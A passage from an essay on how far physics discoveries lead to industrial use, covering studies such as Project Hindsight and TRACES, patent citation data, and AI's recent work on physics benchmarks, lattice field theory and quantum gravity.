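The discoveries in the earlier cases differ by many powers of ten in energy, lifetime and cost. The table compares them with two that industry adopted quickly, radio waves and giant magnetoresistance (the effect that hard disks used to read data). The energy column gives the approximate energy per particle needed to produce the effect, which can be far less than the energy the effect releases. The last column gives the number of years to the first product or service outside research. Some of these figures could shift by several years depending on whether one counts a prototype, a first sale or a working industry.

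| Discovery | Energy needed | Lifetime | Effect on ordinary matter | What producing it takes | Years to industrial use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant magnetoresistance, 1988 | below 1 eV | Permanent | Strong | Very thin metal layers | 9 |
| Radio waves, 1888 | 10⁻⁶ eV | Until something absorbs them | Strong | A coil and a spark gap | about 10 |
| Fission, 1938 | 0.025 eV | Fuel keeps indefinitely | Strong | Uranium and graphite | 16 |
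| Quantum mechanics, 1925–26 | about 1 eV | Permanent | Strong | Very pure crystals | about 25 |
| Stimulated emission, 1917 | about 2 eV | Milliseconds in ruby | Strong | A ruby and a flash lamp | about 45 |
| Positron, 1932 | about 10⁷ eV | Until it meets an electron | Strong | A small accelerator | about 45 |
| Superconductivity, 1911 | 10⁻³ eV | As long as the metal stays cold | Strong | Liquid helium | about 50 |
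| General relativity, 1915 | none | Permanent | 5 parts in 10¹⁰ on a GPS clock | Nothing | 62 |
| Muon, 1936 | over 10⁸ eV | 2.2 microseconds | Moderate | Nothing, if cosmic rays supply it | about 75 |
| Fusion, 1934 | 10⁴ eV | Fuel keeps for years | Strong | Plasma at 100 million degrees | none yet |
| Neutrino, 1956 | about 10⁶ eV | No known decay | Almost none | A nuclear reactor | none yet |
| Bottom quark, 1977 | 10¹⁰ eV | 1.5 picoseconds | Strong | A large accelerator | none yet |
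| Higgs boson, 2012 | 10¹¹ eV | 10⁻²² seconds | None before it decays | The LHC | none yet |

Industry took up effects that lasted long enough to exploit, acted measurably on ordinary matter and didn't cost too much to produce. Neutrinos barely act on matter. Bottom quarks and Higgs bosons decay almost at once, and making them takes a huge machine. Fusion has none of these problems, but it has stayed out of industry because the fuel is hard to heat and hold together.

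Muons take a lot of energy to make and last only two microseconds, but they can be used because cosmic rays supply them. Muon-catalysed fusion would require people to make the muons, and the energy needed has so far ruled it out. General relativity is a clearer exception, since its effect on a satellite's clock is tiny. It became useful because the error builds up throughout the day, and because engineers already had clocks accurate enough to measure it.

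Positrons are useful in hospitals because a scan needs so few of them. A typical injection for a PET scan produces about 3.5 trillion positrons, and their annihilation releases only about half a joule. Making the radioactive fluorine that emits them takes far more energy than that, but this hardly matters because the purpose is to produce an image. Muon imaging and the trials of neutrino detectors at reactors also use particles to carry information. A power source faces a much harder test because it has to return more energy than it took to make.

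Better engineering can cut costs, but it can do little to change a particle's lifetime or how strongly it interacts with other particles. A superintelligence might therefore make fusion economical, and perhaps muon-catalysed fusion too, but the Higgs boson would remain useless to it. The time a discovery has gone unused is much weaker evidence about whether it will ever be used. It took 62 years for general relativity to be used in GPS, so the 14 years since the discovery of the Higgs boson prove very little by themselves.

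### Hindsight and TRACES

These cases are a biased sample, because optimists cite the transistor, sceptics cite the Higgs boson, and hardly anyone writes the history of an obscure result that led nowhere. Project Hindsight, a US Defense Department study in the 1960s led by Chalmers Sherwin and Colonel Raymond Isenson, tried to quantify how much new weapons owed to recent research.

For *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), the final report from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, teams of specialists studied twenty weapon systems and other pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris missile, a cargo aircraft, naval mines and a navigation satellite. They compared each with an older system that did roughly the same job, looked for science and technology that the older one had lacked, and traced each novelty back to "events", meaning a new idea and the work that tested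 it. The report covers 710 events. Sherwin and Isenson had already published the breakdown in 1967. They classed 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science, and only 0.3%, about two events, came from science that nobody had directed at a practical need.

Scientists were furious about Hindsight, and federal research officials also doubted that it had any direct relevance to the usefulness of basic research in general, according to AIP's 1967 news item *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study*. The National Science Foundation, which funds a lot of undirected research, paid for a study of its own. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) examined five innovations: magnetic ferrites (materials then common in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, a way of trapping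 reactive molecules in frozen gas. It traced events as far back as the 1850s. About 70% of them came from research with no practical mission, and these were most frequent twenty to thirty years before the innovation.

Hindsight could hardly have found such events, because it counted only work done after the Second World War. For equipment designed in the 1950s and early 1960s, that left less than twenty years. Hindsight estimated that directed basic research took about nine years to reach a weapon, and that some undirected research took twenty or more. Two of the twenty systems were nuclear warheads, but the discovery of fission did not count towards them, because it happened in 1938 and the older warheads had used it too.

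The TRACES figures make it possible to estimate how much difference the window makes. About 20% of its events were mission-oriented research and 10% were development. If all the development work falls inside the window, a shorter view of the same five innovations would look like this:

| Years counted before the innovation | Undirected events included | Mission-oriented events included | Undirected share of the total |
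|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| 30 | 70% | 78% | about 66% |
| 20 | 30% | 62% | about 48% |
| 10 | 15% | 38% | about 37% |

So a twenty-year window hides most of the undirected research, but still leaves its share far above 0.3%. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from what the two studies chose to examine. Hindsight looked at improvements to existing weapons and left out any science that the old and new versions shared. TRACES included the electron microscope and matrix isolation, which are tools for scientists and so were likely to have grown out of earlier scientific research. Each study's findings also favoured the kind of research its sponsor paid for.

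Another weakness of counting events is that it gives the transistor the same weight as a slightly better fuse. Hindsight's staff knew this. They also wanted to measure the value of research per dollar, but had not managed to by the final report, partly because a better weapon came from a hundred or more advances working together and the credit was hard to divide. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering warned readers not to judge fundamental science by the findings. It thought people who knew no wave mechanics were unlikely to have invented the transistor. It suggested that engineers get much of the benefit of undirected research from their undergraduate courses, where they learn Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations, which are too old for a count of recent events to include.

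### What patents reveal

Patents allow far larger counts, because inventors and patent examiners cite earlier work. In a 2017 article in Science, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones linked 4.8 million US patents with 32 million research papers. A paper that a patent cites directly is one step from technology. A paper that no patent cites, but that a one-step paper cites, is two steps away, and so on. Of the papers cited at least once, 80% connected to a later patent, and 61% of patents connected back to a paper. The typical distance was two to four steps.

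This is good evidence against the idea that most science has no link to technology. It is weaker evidence of usefulness, because citation links multiply quickly. If every paper cites thirty others, a single paper can be linked to as many as 27,000 at the third step back. A theory of an exotic particle could be connected to a patent only because a paper on detectors cited it in the introduction.

Direct citation by patents is a stricter test, and physics does rather badly on it. *Linking Science and Industry* (2025) ranks six fields by how likely a paper is to be cited in a patent. Physics comes fifth, behind genetics, pharmacology, engineering and biochemistry, and ahead of only mathematics. But the physics category includes both semiconductors and quarks, so the ranking can't show whether particle physics is less useful than the study of materials.

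For *Assessment of the socio-economic benefits of CERN activities* (2026), Rosemberg, Brown and colleagues searched for patents that cite CERN's publications from 1989 to 2024. They could match 50,194 publications to a database, and patent applications had cited 648 of them, or 1.3%. About two thirds of the cited publications were engineering papers, mainly on detectors. The delay before the first citation ranged from almost nothing to thirty years, so some recent papers may still be used.

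That pattern fits the distinction between direct applications and spin-offs. CERN's Medipix chips, a spin-off from particle-tracking detectors, now help make medical images and monitor radiation on the International Space Station. Stock exchanges use White Rabbit, a system CERN developed to synchronize clocks for its accelerators. Neither technology depends on what the LHC discovered. According to CERN (2026), companies that received their first order from the laboratory between 2016 and 2024 later increased their stock of patents by 15% more than similar companies did. They presumably learned from building difficult equipment, and would have learned as much if the LHC had not found the Higgs boson.

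Rosemberg and colleagues report that CERN earned an average of 1.5 million Swiss francs a year from its intellectual property between 2007 and 2024, roughly a thousandth of its budget. This income understates the benefit of CERN's technology, because CERN gives a lot of it away, including the Web, which must be worth far more than all the licences.

Citations also can't show whether a company would have done anything differently without the science. To address this, *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) uses a kind of natural experiment: changes in the political make-up of the US congressional subcommittees that set research budgets. These changes give some agencies more money for reasons that have little to do with companies' plans. The economists measured how exposed each company was to the changes and how its own research responded.

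Established companies, which do more than three quarters of business research, responded to university science when it reached them as an invention or a trained scientist. Abstract advances in knowledge had little or no effect on their own. Even the inventions partly replaced work the companies would otherwise have done themselves. The method behind these findings is best at detecting fairly quick responses, so it may miss slow ones for the same reason that Hindsight did.

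In *First-mover Advantage and the Private Value of Public Science*, Arora, Belenzon and Dionisi (2023) find that companies gain little on average from using public science, especially in crowded fields, but gain more when they are the first to use it. If every competitor can read the same paper, competition should pass much of the benefit on to customers, so public science can still be valuable when companies profit little from it.

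Hindsight's teams also found that ideas spread mostly through personal contact between scientists and engineers. If companies ignore papers mainly because nobody on staff can turn them into products, AGI could remove much of that obstacle, because it would have read the literature and could also work on the engineering. Applying known physics in this way seems a more promising route to new technology than finding a new particle. It might produce inventions like the laser, which nobody built for decades even though the physics was known and the parts were available.

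### Flexner and Hertz's waves

The classic defence of research without practical aims is *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge*, a 1939 essay by Abraham Flexner, the first director of the Institute for Advanced Study. Flexner describes asking George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, to name the most useful worker in science. Eastman chose Guglielmo Marconi, the radio pioneer. Flexner replied that Marconi had contributed "merely the last technical detail" and that the real credit belonged to James Clerk Maxwell and Heinrich Hertz, who had no practical objective.

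In 1865 Maxwell published equations for electricity and magnetism which implied that electromagnetic waves should travel through space at the speed of light. Hertz produced these waves in the late 1880s. A spark across a gap between two conductors made current surge back and forth tens of millions of times a second, and a loop of wire elsewhere in the room gave off faint sparks in response. Hertz reflected the waves off a metal sheet to form a stationary pattern, and measured the wavelength from the spacing of the points where the loop's sparks died away. *Not Useless*, a review of the history, dates Marconi's invention of radio to 1895, only seven years after Hertz's main experiments.

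Hertz did not foresee the use of radio waves for communication. In 1889 an engineer asked him whether they could carry telephone calls. Hertz answered that electrical vibrations as slow as speech have enormous wavelengths, and that focusing them would take mirrors the size of a continent. His physics was right, because a wave that vibrates 1,000 times a second is 300 kilometres long. But engineers later used speech to vary the strength of waves that vibrate much faster, which need no such mirrors. Like Rutherford with nuclear power, Hertz ruled out one method and drew too broad a conclusion from that.

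Flexner's argument is strongest where nobody could have set the right goal in advance. A telegraph company that wanted better communication in 1860 would have paid for better cables. It couldn't have ordered research into radio waves, since nobody knew they existed. Directed research like the kind that did so well in Hindsight needs a goal, which undirected research sometimes provides.

Even so, Flexner chose successes and did not count the failures. He accepted that some money would be wasted, in a passage that *the usefulness of useless knowledge* (2012), a post on the blog Backreaction, quotes with approval. He also exaggerated the distance between Maxwell and industry. In the early 1860s Maxwell served on a committee, and measured electrical resistance for it, to establish a standard unit of resistance that telegraph engineers badly needed.

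The bigger problem is that Flexner's argument is about scientists' motives, while usefulness depends on what they study. Hertz's waves cost almost nothing to make, cross any distance and push on the electrons in every piece of wire. They would have been just as useful if Hertz had been hoping to get rich. A physicist at the LHC may be as curious as Hertz was, but any new particles found there would be expensive to make and would probably be short-lived or barely interact with matter.

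### Whether a few large successes are enough

Research that rarely succeeds can still be a good investment. A project pays off on average when the value of a success, multiplied by its probability, is greater than the project's cost. Suppose a discovery on the scale of quantum mechanics added only 1% to the world's output, or about $1.2 trillion a year. One year of that would cover the cost of nearly eighty projects like the LHC, at €13.5 billion each. Ten years of it would cover the cost of several hundred such projects, even if only one of them succeeded.

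No historical record could rule out a chance that small. Physicists have discovered 14 of the Standard Model's 17 particles since 1956, and none of those 14 has led to an industrial product. If each particle had the same independent chance of leading to one, 0 out of 14 would still be compatible with a chance of up to about 19%, at the 95% confidence level. So Wilczek's seventy years without practical results are much weaker evidence than they sound.

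Carroll's argument is stronger evidence against useful new particles. If the Core Theory already covers ordinary matter, the success rate of discoveries like quantum mechanics and radio waves doesn't apply to the particles still to be found. The chance that a collider leads to a discovery as useful as quantum mechanics could be one in a million, in which case even an enormous benefit would not justify the collider's cost on economic grounds.

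Emergent physics is a better place for Flexner's gamble. Giant magnetoresistance and the copper oxide superconductors were both discovered long after physicists knew the basic laws of atoms, and there is no comparable argument that such surprises have run out. Each attempt is also much cheaper. At €3 million per project, the cost of the LHC would pay for 4,500 searches for something strange in a new material. The number of attempts matters a great deal when most of the value comes from rare successes.

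## What AI systems have done in physics so far

By late 2026, the best AI models could do a calculation for less than $3 that would take a leading theorist a day. Physicists had also used AI to search for materials and design experiments, and two had used it to work on the foundations of the Standard Model and of gravity. Nobody had used it to discover a new particle, force or basic law.

### Fifty unpublished calculations

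The clearest measurement is the test on which GPT-6 Astra got 49 out of 50. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected the problems from specialists in fields ranging from fluid flow to black holes. Some contributors used unpublished results from their notes, but more often they altered a calculation from a recent paper so that the answer changed. Each answer had to be easy to check, hard to guess and absent from the literature.

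One problem is to calculate when information starts to come back out of a black hole in a simplified universe with four dimensions. A published paper had solved a similar problem for five dimensions. Solving the four-dimensional version requires finding that paper, reworking its equations and solving them numerically, taking care at the points where they become infinite. This took one of the paper's authors about a day. Two of the weaker models copied the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

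| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without it | Cost per problem with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $0.75 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $6.23 |

Each model took each version of the test only once, so score differences of a few problems mean little. The models did almost as well without web access, which suggests that they have memorized much of the physics literature.

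At first Astra seemed to have solved nearly 90% of the problems. According to Kagan-Kans, the team then showed it the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong. Its response placed the errors in the human solutions. The experts checked, and in every disputed case but one they corrected their own answer to match Astra's. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin who wrote one of the faulty solutions, now uses Astra to check one of his old papers a day and gets comments on nearly all of them.

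Some contributors used AI tools to work out their solutions, so a few answers could have leaked to the companies that train the models. Such leaks seem unlikely to explain a score of 98%, especially since Astra was right where the experts' answers were wrong.

The problem that Astra missed was to find a differential equation that would produce a given curve. No other model solved it either. The solution depends partly on a play on words, so the failure is only weak evidence of a limitation. But going from data to an equation is closer to discovering a law than anything in the black hole example.

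### What a well-defined calculation leaves out

A calculation with a checkable answer comes late in a research project. Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists must first construct a theory, ask a good question about it, and turn that question into something they can calculate. If the calculation is too hard, a good researcher finds an easier one that is still interesting. In the team's experience, current AI agents are bad at changing direction like this, and when asked for new problems they focus on details that people find dull. The team has not measured these weaknesses and doesn't claim they will last.

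Other tests cover longer stretches of research. *PHYRD* (2026) asks models to reproduce and extend published theoretical papers. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, earned 140 of 153 points across 29 tasks in the "Discover" part of the test, but only 2 of 6 on one particle physics task. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) evaluates agents on physics research from start to finish. At its highest setting, Astra spent an average of 1.7 hours and $27 per task, so cost is unlikely to hold AI back in theoretical physics.

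The benefit to a physicist depends on how much of the work is calculation. If calculation takes up a fraction *f* of a project and becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes

1/(1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

times faster. When *f* is one half, even instant calculation only doubles the speed. When *f* is 90%, it makes the project ten times faster. The formula leaves out projects that nobody would have started before. Kagan-Kans mentions a Turkish physicist whose doctoral thesis took a year and 500 pages of hand calculation, and who reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had reproduced its core in 10 hours. At that speed, a physicist can try ideas that would never have been worth a year's work.

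Leading theorists already use AI models in their research. Edward Witten has credited Claude Opus in recent papers, and Juan Maldacena uses OpenAI's models for calculations and literature searches.

### Putting the Standard Model on a lattice

Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and a visiting scientist at OpenAI, has used Astra on a problem over fifty years old. Physicists usually calculate with the Standard Model by treating its forces as small corrections to the motion of free particles, but this doesn't work when the forces are strong. For example, most of the proton's mass comes from the motion and interactions of the quarks and gluons inside it. As Newsroom America's *Physicist Proposes Candidate Lattice Definition of the Standard Model* (2026) explains, physicists can calculate that mass by replacing continuous space and time with a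 grid of points, called a lattice. But nobody had managed to put the whole Standard Model on a lattice, so it had no complete mathematical definition.

The difficulty comes from the weak force, which acts differently on left-handed and right-handed particles. (The handedness of a fast particle is the direction of its spin relative to its motion.) On a lattice with spacing *a*, a particle's momentum *p* enters the simplest equations as

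sin(*ap*)/*a*.

For small *p* this is almost equal to *p*, as it should be. But it is also zero when *p* = *π*/*a*, so the lattice contains a second, unwanted particle. In four dimensions there are 2⁴ = 16 particles instead of one. Half of them are left-handed and half right-handed, so the weak force acts on both kinds equally.

*A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions* (Craig 2026) starts from a method developed in the 1990s that makes the unwanted particles very heavy while keeping left and right separate. Its drawback is that the set of left-handed states depends on the force fields, and the sum of their contributions is ambiguous by a phase, a factor e^(i*φ*), for each arrangement of the fields. Physicists must choose all these phases consistently, without violating the symmetries that define the forces. Martin Lüscher had shown how to do this for forces like electromagnetism,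 but the mathematics of the weak and strong forces is harder.

Craig's construction compares the lattice with a series of finer ones. If the fields change gradually and then return to their starting values, the states on the *n*th lattice pick up a phase *T*ₙ. Comparing each lattice with the next gives the ratio of their phases, and when these ratios are multiplied, everything in the middle cancels:

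(*T*₀/*T*₁)(*T*₁/*T*₂) … (*T*ₙ₋₁/*T*ₙ) = *T*₀/*T*ₙ.

The proof shows that *T*ₙ approaches 1 as the lattices get finer, so the product is the phase *T*₀ that the original lattice needs. It also shows that the contributions from finer lattices shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total, because certain sums over the charges of the Standard Model's particles are exactly zero. The supplementary material includes a check of the main proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step.

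Craig chose the problem and had a strategy for solving it, but had been unable to prove that the strategy worked in every case. Astra took the lead on the detailed proof, which is a much larger contribution than doing one of Chandra and colleagues' calculations.

Craig calls the result a "candidate" definition, and his account for OpenAI is titled *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice*. The construction works for a fixed lattice and for fields that don't vary too sharply from point to point. A complete definition would also have to reproduce the Standard Model as the lattice spacing shrinks. Computing with it may also be difficult, because contributions with different phases largely cancel, which makes the random sampling that physicists use for the strong force work badly.

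The work has no foreseeable industrial use. It makes a known theory more precise and gives no reason to expect atoms or nuclei to behave differently.

### A quantum theory of gravity

In November 2026 Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a Stanford physicist, published a more ambitious paper written with Astra's help. *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Chandrasekaran also works on OpenAI's reasoning team, and that the collaboration took many months and about 400 million tokens (word fragments that language models process). Chandrasekaran's paper credits Astra with helping to develop several calculations and proofs but doesn't specify which steps Astra contributed.

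When physicists apply the usual methods of quantum theory to general relativity, the corrections become infinite in ways they can't remove. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, tries to avoid this by the following steps:

1. Take a region called a causal diamond, which contains every event that can be affected by one chosen event and can itself affect a second, later one. Two light cones bound it, and they meet in a closed surface called the corner.
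2. Describe the gravitational field by its values on the light cones. Einstein's equations allow only some combinations of values, and on a light cone it is possible to work out exactly which.
3. Turn the values that remain free into quantum quantities.
4. Define a "clock" that measures how far a light ray travels from near the start of the diamond to the corner. Gravitational waves increase the reading, so a limit on the reading also limits the waves and the area of the corner.
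5. Argue that a diamond with a limited reading has only a finite number of independent quantum states.

From this Chandrasekaran derives the standard formula for the entropy of a black hole,

*S* = *kc*³*A*/(4*Għ*),

where *A* is the area of its horizon. The paper also derives a small correction to this formula that agrees with an earlier calculation by Ashoke Sen, and recovers Einstein's equations with their first quantum corrections at low energies.

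Any serious theory of quantum gravity should pass these checks, but they only compare it with other theories. Nobody has measured the entropy of a black hole. A black hole with the Sun's mass should have a temperature of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ K, over forty million times colder than the radiation that fills space. The paper also predicts that the corner's area can have only certain values. The natural unit of area in quantum gravity is about 10⁻⁷⁰ square metres, about 10⁴⁰ times smaller than the cross-section of a proton, so no foreseeable experiment could detect the steps between these values.

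Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London who works on a rival approach, replied within a day. In *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026) he accepts that the classical part of the paper looks sound, but objects that it assumes, rather than shows, that the quantum theory has a basic symmetry of general relativity. He also had Claude agents list the known obstacles to this kind of theory. They found 21 and judged that the paper solves one, sidesteps seven, handles six only by assumption and doesn't mention the other seven. Oppenheim had not checked every detail of the agents' work.

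The most specific criticism concerns the clock. Mogni (2026), in *Comment on "An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone"*, considers shorter and shorter stretches of a light ray. The uncertainty principle forces the gravitational field to fluctuate, and on a stretch of length *h* the minimum fluctuation grows like 1/*h*. If a fixed length of the ray is divided into *N* pieces, each contributes an amount that grows like *N*, so the total grows like *N*². Since fluctuations can only increase the clock reading, even the lowest possible reading passes any limit as *N* increases, and no quantum states remain inside the diamond.

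Subtracting the fluctuations of empty space would prevent this. But then the readings might no longer limit the area, and Mogni proves that, for one simplified version of the subtracted clock, infinitely many states fit below the limit. These proofs use simplified versions of the theory, and the full theory might not have this problem, but the paper's claim that the number of states is finite remains unproved. Mogni and Oppenheim both also object that the argument for finiteness relies on something that holds only if the number of states is finite.

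Others were divided. *AI辅助提出量子引力新框架引争议* (张, 2026), a report in a Chinese science newspaper, gives three of their views. The mathematician Peter Woit saw no real progress. The astrophysicist Hontas Farmer said the paper overlaps with earlier work and makes no new testable prediction. The theoretical physicist Nirmalya Kajuri thought the paper made some progress, but that a similar one would have received much less attention before AI.

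Oppenheim points out that physics has nothing like Lean for checking whether a proposed theory is right. A computer can verify Craig's proof because the conditions that a lattice definition must meet are mathematical. It could also find gaps in a theory of gravity, but a consistent theory might still not describe our universe.

Industry would probably have no use for a correct theory of quantum gravity if one were found now. For new physics at 10²⁸ eV, the estimate used earlier for chemistry gives an effect of about one part in 10⁵⁴. Chandrasekaran's theory also can't yet describe a machine, because it contains only gravity, with no electrons or light.

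### Has AI produced a new framework?

In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) divide discoveries in physics into three categories:

| Category | What it contains | Human examples | AI examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Solutions, predictions and devices | The transistor | Protein structures, weather forecasts |
| B | Equations and laws | Kepler's laws, the band theory of semiconductors | A formula for the concentration of dark matter |
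| C | Principles and mathematical frameworks | Calculus, the mathematics of quantum mechanics | None |

By one account, AI has gone through the stages of physics in reverse order. People first learned to predict eclipses from patterns, then found laws such as Kepler's, and finally developed theories based on principles. Early AI programs searched for explicit equations, while later successes such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, give accurate answers without a formula.

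They think AI is creative enough, since it has disproved famous mathematical conjectures in surprising ways, but lacks the ability to judge which ideas are worth years of effort. Physicists rarely write down how they make these judgments, so models have little to learn from. Training also pushes models towards the consensus of a field, while Bednorz and Müller found the copper oxide superconductors by going against it.

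Results since July 2026 have not filled the empty box in the table. Chandra and colleagues wrote in October that autonomous agents had not yet achieved a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. They do count the solution of a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, among AI's mathematical successes. OpenAI's proof, released in September, shows that a solution can become infinite in a finite time. But the equations date from the nineteenth century, and in a real fluid they would stop being accurate before a solution became infinite, because fluids consist of molecules. Craig's work completes a programme that Lüscher laid out. Only Chandrasekaran attempts something like Category C, and critics have given good reasons to doubt that the attempt succeeds.

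The claim about AI moving backwards has held up less well, because the most prominent results since July, including Craig's, are explicit proofs that people or computers can check. Shalyt and colleagues do say that the trend reflects what researchers have chosen to build, not a law of AI.

The absence of Category C frameworks from AI so far is also weak evidence about what AGI could do. At a rough guess, physicists have invented one every thirty years or so since Newton, so a few years of capable AI is too short a time to expect another. Industry may not need a new framework either. In this classification, the transistor belongs to Category A, and band theory and stimulated emission belong to Category B. All three relied on quantum mechanics, an existing framework that AI can also use.

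### Testing a model on the physics of 1911

AI might also have failed to find the next general relativity because there is no simple, testable theory left to find. Shalyt and colleagues suggest two ways to distinguish a weakness in AI from a shortage of discoverable physics. One is to test whether AI systems can work out the hidden laws of artificial worlds. The other, proposed by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is to train a model only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity. A recent experiment called Machina Mirabilis attempted a test of this second kind.

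If AI systems passed such tests but still found nothing comparable in the real world, that would suggest the remaining theories are too complicated or too hard to test. If they failed the tests, the lack of discoveries could be due to the AI's limitations.

The 1911 test would be less demanding than it sounds. By then Einstein had published special relativity and the equivalence principle, mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory. Success would show that a model could combine these ingredients, a great achievement that took Einstein four more years. Testing whether a model could come up with the equivalence principle itself would require a cutoff before 1907.

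A failure would also be hard to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than modern models train on, and the model would probably be weak at everything. Adding modern text or modern human feedback would help, but could also give away the answer. Artificial worlds avoid both problems, because researchers can use the strongest models and invent as many sets of laws as they like. However, the designers would presumably choose laws they could write down themselves.

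### Regularities without simple laws

The economist Noah Smith suggested in a 2023 essay, *The Third Magic*, that AI may not need laws of this kind. Science has looked for principles simple enough for people to write down and use. Some parts of the world may have regularities too complex for that, and AI might predict and control those parts even if nobody understood how.

Shalyt and colleagues give a physical reason to take this seriously. Simple laws tend to exist where scales separate, as when an effective field theory leaves out high-energy details. Scales often don't separate this way for electrons in a solid, or in many problems in chemistry and biology. Accurate prediction without an explanation may be the best anyone can do there. These fields are also the closest to industry, so Smith's idea suits emergent physics much better than the search for new particles.

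Prediction without understanding has limits. Ancient astronomers knew that 235 lunar months last almost exactly 19 years. The two periods differ by about two hours, and people used this rule to keep calendars for centuries without knowing anything about gravity. But the rule describes only the Moon's existing motion, so it would not help anyone launch a satellite. Similarly, a model trained on known materials may be unreliable for a material unlike any of them, which is the kind of material a major discovery would involve.

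Physicists have further reasons to want an explanation. Shalyt and colleagues borrow the philosopher Mario Bunge's point that a theory which only connects inputs with outputs offers nothing to question or prove wrong. When such a model makes a bad prediction, its makers can retrain it, but they don't learn which assumption was false. They also have a harder time knowing when to trust it. Still, Shalyt and colleagues suggest that AI systems may develop mathematics they can share with each other but not explain to us, in which case insisting on human understanding might slow progress. People would then need another way to recognize a discovery, such as measuring how much data it compresses.

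Researchers may later come to understand an AI result that is opaque at first. For example, an Anthropic model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, but its construction was hard to follow. Mathematicians then worked out the geometry behind it and generalized it.

Industry can use a result that nobody understands if the product works reliably, as it did with early rectifiers. Quantum mechanics later helped engineers learn from failures. An AI that could both predict successes and diagnose failures might give engineers the same help without a theory that people could read.

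## How far discovery depends on new experiments

If several theories agree with every measurement so far, thinking harder can't show which of them is true. Dario Amodei builds on this in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay about the five to ten years after AI surpasses Nobel laureates in most fields. He argues that more intelligence does little good once something else runs short, such as data, time for experiments or people's consent, just as an air force gains little from more pilots once every plane has one.

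Amodei uses particle physics as his example of a field short of data. Physicists have proposed many theories, but accelerators provide too little evidence to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, "other than perhaps by speeding up the construction of a bigger accelerator".

He is far more hopeful about biology, partly because many breakthroughs there could have come sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. By the same test, particle physics does look short of data. After theorists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964, it took 48 years to develop the equipment and find it, and the same process took 99 years for gravitational waves.

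### Three frames of a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, takes nearly the opposite view. In his story *That Alien Message* (2008), humanity receives a signal from outside its universe at one bit per second. Within hours, people notice that neighbouring groups of bits are more alike than they would be by chance, and start to treat the signal as a picture. Yudkowsky also claims that a superintelligence watching webcam video of a falling apple would have thought of general relativity by the third frame. It might still favour Newton's theory, but it would consider general relativity a serious candidate.

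A computational physicist who blogs as titotal calls this "wrong, or at least misleading", because such frames can't single out general relativity. A rough calculation supports the objection. At 30 frames a second, three frames cover a fifteenth of a second. An apple released at the first frame falls 2.2 centimetres in that time and reaches a speed *v* of 0.65 metres per second. Relativity changes its motion by a fraction of about *v*²/*c*², or 5 × 10⁻¹⁸. Detecting that change would require locating the apple to within 10⁻¹⁹ metres, less than a ten-thousandth of the width of a proton.

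Intelligence can't make up for this. By Bayes' rule, the odds between theories *A* and *B* after seeing data *D* are

*P*(*A*|*D*)/*P*(*B*|*D*) = [*P*(*D*|*A*)/*P*(*D*|*B*)] × [*P*(*A*)/*P*(*B*)].

If both theories predict the same data, the first factor on the right is 1, so observing the data doesn't change the odds. The prior odds usually favour the simpler theory, which for a falling apple is Newton's.

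Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that the picture shows more than the fall. Soft shadows and colours on the apple's skin carry information about light, and a good enough theory of light leads towards relativity. That may save the literal claim, which is only that the superintelligence would think of relativity. But physicists at the frontier already have plenty of theories. In *The Case for Space-Based Particle Colliders*, Danchev, Dyer and colleagues (2026) complain that many of these can be adjusted to fit anything a realistic collider might see. Chandrasekaran's theory of gravity, written with an AI model's help, adds another to the list.

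### What existing data could still settle

Yudkowsky's broader point, that people learn less from data than they could, has better support. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory. In 1915, when that evidence was 56 years old, Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the discrepancy without any adjustable parameters.

The Standard Model contains about 25 numbers that physicists have to measure because no theory predicts them. One is the muon's mass divided by the electron's, 206.76828, which they know to about two parts in a hundred million. A simple theory that produced this number and several of the others would be convincing without any new experiment.

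Physicists have looked for such patterns. In the early 1980s Yoshio Koide noticed that the masses of the electron, the muon and their heavier relative, the tau, fit

(*m*ₑ + *m*μ + *m*τ) / (√*m*ₑ + √*m*μ + √*m*τ)² = 2/3

to about one part in 100,000. Nobody knows whether this means anything. An AI could search for better formulas, but one that tried a hundred million of them should expect to find some impressive matches by luck.

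Bunches of protons cross about 40 million times a second in each of the LHC's two largest detectors, which permanently record only a few thousand of these crossings. If the rules for selecting which crossings to keep reject an unexpected kind of event, no later analysis can recover it. A superintelligence could write better rules, but they would apply only to future collisions.

A theory that explained the muon's mass would not change the measured value, which engineers can already look up. To be useful, the theory would also have to predict something nobody had noticed, and someone would then need to test that prediction.

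### How large a collider would have to be

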